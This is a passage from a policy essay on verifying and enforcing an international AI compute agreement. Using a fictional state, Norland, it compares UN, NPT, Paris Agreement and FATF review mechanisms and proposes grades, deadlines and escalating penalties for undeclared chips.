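If each check wrongly raised an alarm about an honest state 5 per cent of the time, four independent checks would produce at least one false alarm for 19 per cent of honest states. If a state initially had a 10 per cent chance of having a hidden site, an alarm from a single check would raise that chance only to about 53 per cent. Such an alarm would be a strong reason to investigate the state, though weak grounds for accusing it.

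### How much doubt an agreement can bear

No set of checks will bring the doubt to zero, so governments have to decide how much they can accept. Baker and colleagues note that an inspecting state might consider 90 per cent confidence sufficient. Whether it is depends on what the state would lose by being wrong. Let B be what a country gains from an agreement if the other side is honest, and L what it loses if the other side has a hidden site. The agreement is worth joining if the chance of a hidden site is below

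B / (B + L)

The losses in this table are invented, but the order is probably right:

| Agreement | Loss if deceived | Highest acceptable doubt | Are four clean checks enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| States report chips and runs, but may build what they like | 5 times the gain | 17% | Yes, even if the checks fail together |
| States limit the size of training runs | 30 times the gain | 3% | Only if the checks are nearly independent |
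| States halt the most advanced AI work | 200 times the gain | 0.5% | No |

An agreement that only requires disclosure can tolerate the most doubt because Norland's neighbour continues its own AI work. A hidden site would surprise the neighbour but wouldn't leave it defenceless. Under a halt, the neighbour would have stopped while Norland went on, and might never catch up. But a government that thinks an unrestricted race would probably end in disaster has much more to gain from a halt. If the possible loss were only ten times the gain, the government could accept a doubt of 9 per cent, and even four checks that fail together would be enough.

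The chance that at least one member is hiding a site also rises with the number of members. If 40 states each had an independent 0.7 per cent chance of hiding one, the overall chance would be about 24 per cent. Most of those states would have too few chips to cause concern, so inspectors should spend most of their time on the few countries where a hidden site could be large.

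## Running the periodic review and attaching consequences

Suppose inspectors find that 6,000 of the chips delivered to Norland are missing from its declaration. Someone has to ask Norland to explain, judge its answer and decide what happens if it gives none. Governments already do this in other fields, with widely varying results.

### Six choices in four existing reviews

The designers of a review must decide who conducts it, what evidence reviewers may use besides the state's own report, whether the state must respond, whether findings are graded, who follows up, and what a state loses by staying silent.

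Four international reviews show the range of existing practice. The UN's Universal Periodic Review (UPR) covers human rights in every member state. Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) normally hold a conference every five years to review how well they are keeping the treaty. The Paris Agreement requires governments to report on their climate policies. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, evaluates countries' defences against money laundering and terrorist financing.

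| | UPR | NPT conference | Paris Agreement | FATF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reviews** | Any UN member state | All members together | Technical experts, then other governments | Trained assessors, then all members |
| **Outside evidence** | UN documents, submissions from outside groups | Whatever members bring | Little; experts work mainly from the state's report | Visits, interviews with banks and police |
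| **Must the state answer?** | Expected to | No | Must take part in questioning | In effect, since it must show that its controls work |
| **Grades** | None | None | None | Yes, on four-point scales |
| **Follow-up** | Next review | Next conference | Letters from a committee | Action plan with deadlines |
| **Cost of silence** | Postponement | None | The committee may name the state | Poor grades and possible listing |

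Any member can block the NPT conference's final document, including a member that the document criticises. The 2026 conference ended in May without agreement after four weeks, the third failure in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. The last agreed document dates from 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. An AI review would probably end the same way if Norland could veto findings about itself.

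### When a state does not turn up

The UPR draws on much more evidence. Reviewers receive the state's own report, a compilation of UN documents and a summary of submissions from outside groups, according to UNDG, a group of UN development agencies. The session lasts three and a half hours. In November 2024, 88 states made 279 recommendations to Nicaragua, so each state would have had less than two and a half minutes to speak, even with no time set aside for Nicaragua. The state under review then "supports" or merely "notes" each recommendation. In 2018 Israel supported 70 of 240 and noted the rest.

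*The Relational Politics of Shame* (Terman and Voeten, 2018) also found that governments criticised their allies less harshly in these reviews, but that states were more willing to accept criticism from an ally. Norland's rival would therefore ask harder questions than its allies would, but the allies would have a better chance of getting Norland to act. An AI review needs both rivals and allies as reviewers, with independent staff to write the findings.

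For most of its history, the UN Human Rights Council could claim that every state took part in its Universal Periodic Review. The United States missed its review in November 2025 and the rescheduled one on 10 November 2026. That morning a State Department spokesperson said "we give no credibility to the agency", according to ABC News' *The US to become first nation to fully shun a UN Human* (2026). The Council says that a review can't go ahead without the state concerned, so a government can prevent its own review by not attending.

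Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) calls on UN member states to make sure that the US absence from its review has consequences, and ISHR's *US skipping mandatory review requires immediate response from UN Human Rights Council* (2026) calls for tighter scrutiny of the country. The Human Rights Council's founding rules and past practice offer little guidance. Lane and Storey (2026) point out in *Achieving Universality* that the rules mention "persistent non-cooperation" but don't specify what follows a second absence. In earlier cases, the council expressed regret, asked the state to return and set a new date.

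That response worked once, with Israel, which boycotted its review in January 2013 but appeared in October after months of diplomacy. It hasn't worked with Nicaragua, which announced in February 2025 that it was leaving the council and has never answered its 279 recommendations.

Other absences deserve more patience. According to Lane and Storey, Cabo Verde filed no report in 2008 because it lacked staff, Ukraine asked for a delay because of the war, and Myanmar's review stalled because two rival governments claimed to represent it. An AI treaty could let a state ask in advance for one deferral to a fixed date. If the state still doesn't appear, the review should go ahead using the Secretariat's evidence.

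### Chasing late climate reports

Most states that must report under the Paris Agreement have done so. By July 2026, 105 of these 119 states had filed all the required information, according to the *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026) from the UN's climate secretariat, UNFCCC. The poorest countries and small island states may report when they choose. Including them, 140 states had filed a first report by 17 November, experts had reviewed 112 reports, and 80 states had taken questions from their peers, according to a draft summit decision, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026).

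The Paris Agreement's 12-member compliance committee pursues missing reports. It opened 208 cases in 2025, most of them over late climate plans, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). Between October 2025 and March 2026, governments submitted 75 new plans and 13 of the overdue reports. The committee's letters may have helped, but a climate summit in November 2025 also gave governments a reason to finish their plans.

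Twelve states still hadn't replied to any letter by July 2026, and the committee's members disagreed about whether to name them. In September they decided to name persistent cases. By the time the annual report came out, only the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and North Korea remained, according to UA.News' *Paris Agreement Committee names three countries without NDCs*. The fall from twelve to three is encouraging, but we can't attribute it to the threat of publicity alone, because the committee had also sent reminders and invited all twelve to a meeting.

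The committee has much less power over a state that files a bad report than over one that files nothing. It sends letters to governments that don't report, but it may look into "significant and persistent inconsistencies" only if the state consents, and in July its members were still discussing criteria for "significant" and "persistent". The penalties for late filers that were rejected at the WTO would not have addressed misleading reports either.

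The process is also short of time. About 37 states answer their peers' questions at each session, and 108 will still be waiting after November 2026. Those states need three more sessions, which are held twice a year, but the next round of questioning should start at the end of 2027, after only one of them. An AI review with the same capacity would have to question the states with the most compute first.

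### Grades and the grey list

FATF grades a country on 40 recommendations about its laws and institutions, and separately on 11 outcomes that show whether those laws work in practice. The outcome grades matter because a country can do well on the recommendations with laws that nobody enforces. Assessors visit the country, and the burden of proof is on the government. FATF members then discuss and adopt the report.

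A country with serious weaknesses can be put on the FATF's "grey list". It agrees to an action plan with deadlines, and comes off the list once assessors have visited and confirmed that it completed the plan. In October 2026, Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco left the list this way, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). FATF members also warned Vietnam that they would consider further steps if it made no tangible progress by February 2027.

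A separate blacklist covers Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only to require closer checks on customers linked to Myanmar. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) stresses that grey-listing doesn't by itself oblige banks to apply stricter checks to every customer with a link to the country. Banks that pull back further do so by choice, using the list as a guide to where the risk is.

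An AI treaty could borrow the grades without the financial machinery. Each part of Norland's declaration would receive one of four:

- *Confirmed*: inspectors can skip the routine visit next year.
- *Unresolved*: Norland has 30 days to supply evidence, and then inspectors visit.
- *Contradicted*: Norland must correct the figure within 60 days and face a special review.
- *Not filed*: penalties begin on a fixed timetable.

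The Secretariat would assign the grades, which would stand unless two thirds of the other members voted to change them. A reply of "We have noted the question" would count as no evidence. Every grade would lead to an action by someone, so the review would pass the earlier test for emptiness.

### Whether reviews change what governments do

Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, studied governments' reports to the UN committee that monitors the Convention against Torture. They found that taking part in the reporting process was associated with less widespread torture. They argue that the process helps people at home put pressure on their government, as activists write rival reports, newspapers cover the hearing and members of parliament ask questions. However, governments that report carefully may be the ones already planning to improve, and statistical controls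 can only partly correct for this.

This mechanism depends on people being able to see what their government reported. If Norland's declaration is mostly secret, its parliament can use only what the Secretariat publishes, which is a good reason to publish the grades.

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) compared how soon countries on and off FATF's list made terrorist financing a crime, and found that listing sped this up. She argues that banks move business away from listed countries, which gives governments a reason to act even without diplomatic pressure.

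Estimates of that market pressure vary. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, by the IMF economists Kida and Paetzold (2021), used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when a country was grey-listed. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, by Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), found up to 10 per cent fewer incoming cross-border payments and no change in outgoing ones. FATF lists countries because their controls are weak, and investors may have been leaving them anyway, so the capital inflow estimate may overstate the effect.

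Listing also produces laws faster than results. FATF reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that most still struggled to make them work. In the least developed countries, assessors rated 84 per cent of outcomes as having low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Under similar pressure, Norland might pass a good law on chip records without hiring anyone to check the records.

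Publicity alone has a poorer record. Hafner-Burton (2008), in *Sticks and Stones*, followed 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 and found that governments singled out for human rights abuses often continued them, and sometimes increased the violence. Her study covers criticism by campaigners, newspapers and the UN, which is less structured than a review. Together with Morse's findings, though, it suggests that a bad grade changes conduct mainly when someone who controls money, votes or chips responds to it. Chip suppliers, cloud companies and insurers could play the role that banks play for FATF, but nobody has tested whether they would.

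### How quickly a review goes out of date

METR found in November 2026 that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. After t months at that rate, it will have grown by a factor of

2^(t / 3.6)

If the current trend held, the length of tasks AI models can manage would double ten times over a three-year review cycle, growing about a thousandfold. Public models that now manage 27-hour tasks would then manage tasks that take a skilled person more than 13 years. The trend could slow, so this is not a forecast. At the earlier pace of one doubling every seven months, task length would grow 35-fold over the same three years. The next table compares the faster rate with growth in the world's stock of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year.

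| Time between reports | Growth in task length | Growth in chips |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 3% | 2% |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 1 year | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 3 years | 1,000-fold | 36-fold |
| 5 years | 100,000-fold | 390-fold |

Delays in processing matter as much as the interval between reports. A synthesis of the first Paris transparency reports was published in October 2026 but covers progress in 2020–2022, according to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026). That delay may be tolerable for power stations that last 40 years, but for AI the time between the end of 2022 and publication would amount to almost 13 doublings at the current rate.

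An annual review is frequent enough for questions whose answers change slowly, such as whether Norland's chip register is reliable and who has the authority to inspect the defence site. It gives officials time to prepare and other states time to read. But if members met in September to discuss figures from 31 December, task length would have grown almost sixfold by then.

Quarterly filings suit chip counts, which would then be out of date by at most about a third. Forty states would submit 160 filings a year, most of little interest, so the treaty could exempt states with fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents.

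Training runs and dangerous new abilities can't wait for a quarterly form, so the model clause already requires separate notice of a large run. Some events should also trigger a review outside the schedule:

- a run ten times larger than the state's previous record
- a model that crosses an agreed danger level
- a serious incident that affects another country
- a gap of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents between a declaration and the delivery records

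The usual worry is that rivals will use triggers to harass each other. To limit this, only the Secretariat could open a special review on its own initiative, and each state could demand no more than two a year.

### Updating thresholds without a new treaty

Renegotiating a treaty takes years, so its numerical thresholds should be easier to change than the rest of the text. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares several proposals. Under one, members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute threshold. Under another, thresholds would be revised as often as every couple of months. Domestic laws such as the EU's AI Act make an agency responsible for updating thresholds.

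Revising the threshold every two months would track the technology best, but it could then change once or twice during a 100-day training run, so the rule would have to fix each run's threshold on the day the run starts. Letting an agency set the threshold would also be fast, but governments are less likely to trust a foreign official with that decision.

Other treaties offer a middle way. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member about six months later without ratification. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for changing its lists of chemicals, which members used to add the Novichok nerve agents after the 2018 poisonings in Salisbury, England. The first proposal came in October 2018 and the change took effect in June 2020. That was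 quick for diplomacy, but 20 months is long enough for the length of tasks AI can complete to double more than five times.

By this standard the model clause is too slow. It has members vote every 24 months and halves any figure they can't agree on. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two thirds a year, it will fall to a ninth of its current level in that time. An annual vote with a default cut of two thirds would keep up. This change would also make many more runs notifiable, because the number of chips is growing while the threshold falls, so routine runs would need a much shorter notification form.

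### Consequences short of force

The mildest penalty is a public list of late filers. It costs almost nothing to publish and gives journalists and members of parliament something to ask about. The Paris committee took until October 2026 to name states whose climate plans were due in February 2025. Publishing the list automatically a week after each deadline would avoid arguments about whether to name anyone.

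Taking away a member's vote is a stronger step. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member that owes two full years of contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly, unless the assembly excuses it. In 1999 the United States came close to losing its vote and paid enough to keep it. But in 1964, when the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for peacekeeping, the assembly avoided votes for a whole session so that it would not have to apply the rule. An automatic penalty can still fail if the other members are afraid to enforce it against a great power.

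The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has gone furthest in punishing false figures. In 2007 Argentina's government replaced senior staff at the national statistics institute, and reported inflation fell well below what shoppers experienced. The government had a financial motive, since it paid less on inflation-linked bonds when the official figure was low. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites and found inflation nearly three times the official rate. His data came from a source the government didn't control, as chip delivery records would for Norland.

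IMF members must supply accurate economic data. In February 2013, after repeated warnings, the IMF censured Argentina, its first censure of any member. The next steps would have been to cut off the country's access to loans, then suspend its voting rights and finally expel it. A year later Argentina introduced a new price index, which initially showed monthly inflation of 3.7 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent the month before under the old index. Doubts about the data continued until a new government took office in December 2015 and rebuilt the statistics. The IMF lifted the censure in November 2016.

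The censure probably hastened the new index, but fully repairing the figures took nine years and a change of government. A penalty has to remove something the state is using, and the threat to cut off loans was weak because Argentina had repaid the fund in 2006 and wasn't borrowing.

Under matching suspension, a state that withholds its reports loses access to other states' reports. If Norland withholds its chip counts, for example, it no longer sees anyone else's. The other states should keep filing with the Secretariat, so that one late filer doesn't end the exchange for everyone. New START had no third party to receive reports, so Russia's suspension in 2023 ended the exchange for both sides.

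Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes the strongest incentive, which is access to the latest chips. An international agency would check whether each country properly regulates its most advanced AI, and under a "Secure Chips Agreement" only countries that complied could import those chips. The agreement would start with a registry that gives each chip a unique number, then add random audits and records of every sale, and later add security features on the chips themselves.

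Belfield argues that this could work better for chips than for nuclear goods. Each item that the main group of nuclear suppliers controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He notes that his case would weaken if developers learned to train the best models with far less compute.

A treaty that only requires disclosure could make chip sales to a state depend on whether it files its declaration, rather than on whether it regulates AI. The penalty for not filing would grow with time. Norland would keep its 200,000 chips, but if it bought none for a year while the world's stock grew 3.3-fold, its share of that stock would fall to 30 per cent of its earlier level. Stopping sales might also lead Norland to buy from smugglers, which would make its next declaration even less reliable. Suppliers should therefore stop sales only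 after milder steps have failed, and resume them as soon as Norland files.

For any part of a declaration that Norland doesn't file, or any question it doesn't answer, the penalties could follow a fixed timetable:

| Days late | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 7 | The Secretariat names Norland on a public list |
| 30 | Norland loses access to other states' confidential reports |
| 90 | Norland loses its vote on thresholds |
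| 180 | Suppliers stop new chip deliveries |

### What would bind Washington or Beijing

All of these consequences would affect Norland, but fewer would affect the two countries that matter most. The entries below are judgements that could change if either country's government changes.

| Consequence | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Public list | Weak with the present administration, stronger in Congress | Weak at home, some cost abroad because Beijing says it favours global rules |
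| Loss of votes | Moderate, if votes set the thresholds | Moderate, for the same reason |
| Formal censure | Weak | Weak |
| Matching suspension | Strong, if it values Chinese data | Strong, if it values American data |
| No new chips | Almost none, since American companies design most of them | Limited, since Washington already restricts sales |

The United States has shown little fear of criticism. It skipped its human rights review and, according to Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026), has left the Paris Agreement for a second time. But it has stayed in FATF, which serves its own campaign against terrorist financing and sanctions evasion. In 2016 FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies. Congress passed a law on this in January 2021, though the low grade was only one of several arguments for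 it. FATF raised the grade in 2024, but that didn't stop the Treasury from exempting American companies from reporting their owners a year later. FATF members adopted a new evaluation of the United States in October 2026 and plan to publish it in December.

For China, access to American chips is more promising as a reward than as a penalty. The United States can't punish China by withholding chips it already bars China from buying, but China might file accurate declarations in return for some of them. To offer this, Washington would have to give up part of an advantage it has spent years protecting, and it is currently tightening the restrictions.

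That leaves matching suspension as the consequence most likely to influence both governments. It works only while each values the other's reports. If one becomes sure of a lasting lead, or comes to believe the other's figures are false, it would lose little if the other suspended its reports.

### Whether penalties drive states out

Some diplomats would object that a state facing penalties will leave, so a friendly process that includes everyone is better than a strict one without the countries that matter. The Paris committee follows this thinking and describes itself as non-punitive. Canada's exit from the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, supports the objection. Under Kyoto, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30 per cent in the next period. Canada's emissions were far above its target when it announced in December 2011 that it was leaving.

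The United States has withdrawn from the UPR and the Paris Agreement, neither of which could have penalised it, while Argentina stayed in the IMF throughout its censure. FATF has perhaps the harshest consequences of the four reviews, but it evaluates and lists countries whether or not they are members, so leaving it would be pointless.

A state has reason to stay if

m − p > x

A state will accept a penalty and stay in the agreement only if membership, minus the penalty, is worth at least as much to it as being outside. If membership is worth 10 to a state and being outside is worth 4, it will accept a penalty of up to 6. If suppliers also refuse to sell chips to states that leave, the value of being outside might fall to 1, and the state would accept a penalty of up to 9. Drafters who want stronger penalties should therefore first make leaving less attractive. They could require a year's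 notice of withdrawal, with inspections continuing during that year.

How much a state must do to end the penalty also matters. Canada's government put the cost of meeting its Kyoto target at 14 billion Canadian dollars, whereas Norland can end its penalties by sending in a form. This argument fails if the form would reveal something Norland is determined to hide, but its departure would then at least warn the neighbours.

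### A year in Norland

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 31 January | Norland files its annual declaration, with chip counts for 31 December |
| 1 February | Last day to give notice of the company's run, due to start on 3 March |
| 7 February | The Secretariat publishes the list of who filed on time |
| 1 March | The Secretariat asks about 6,000 chips that appear in delivery records but not in the declaration |
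| 31 March | Deadline for Norland's answer |
| 14 April | Inspectors visit the ministry's warehouse |
| 30 April | First quarterly chip update, with the corrected figure |
| 11 June | The company's run ends |
| 11 July | Deadline for the report on the run and the yes-or-no test results |
| 31 July | Second quarterly update |
| September | Annual review: other states question Norland, and the Secretariat publishes its grades |
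| 31 October | Third quarterly update |
| November | Members vote on the thresholds |

The chip count in Norland's January declaration is disputed. Norland declared 180,000 chips on its own territory, 6,000 fewer than the records imply, and a neighbour suspects a secret site.

On 28 March Norland replies that the missing chips arrived in December and are still in crates. Its official had taken "chips on 31 December" to mean chips that were installed and running. The explanation is plausible but unverified, so the Secretariat grades the chip count "unresolved" and sends inspectors. The ministry covers the unrelated equipment in the warehouse, and the inspectors check serial numbers. They find 5,700 of the missing chips.

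The other 300 chips could perform about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, less than half the threshold. Norland corrects its declaration to 185,700, and the Secretariat changes the grade to "confirmed" with a note about those 300. In September the neighbour asks about them again, and Norland produces an insurance claim for a damaged shipment. In November members change the form to cover all chips delivered, installed or not.

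If Norland had ignored the question instead, its name would have gone on the public list on 7 April. It would have lost access to other states' confidential reports on 30 April, its vote on 29 June and access to new chips on 27 September. By then the 6,000 chips could have performed 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP since the March deadline, almost four times the notification threshold. Members who find that too much could halve every interval, but an honest official would then have less time to find a missing crate.
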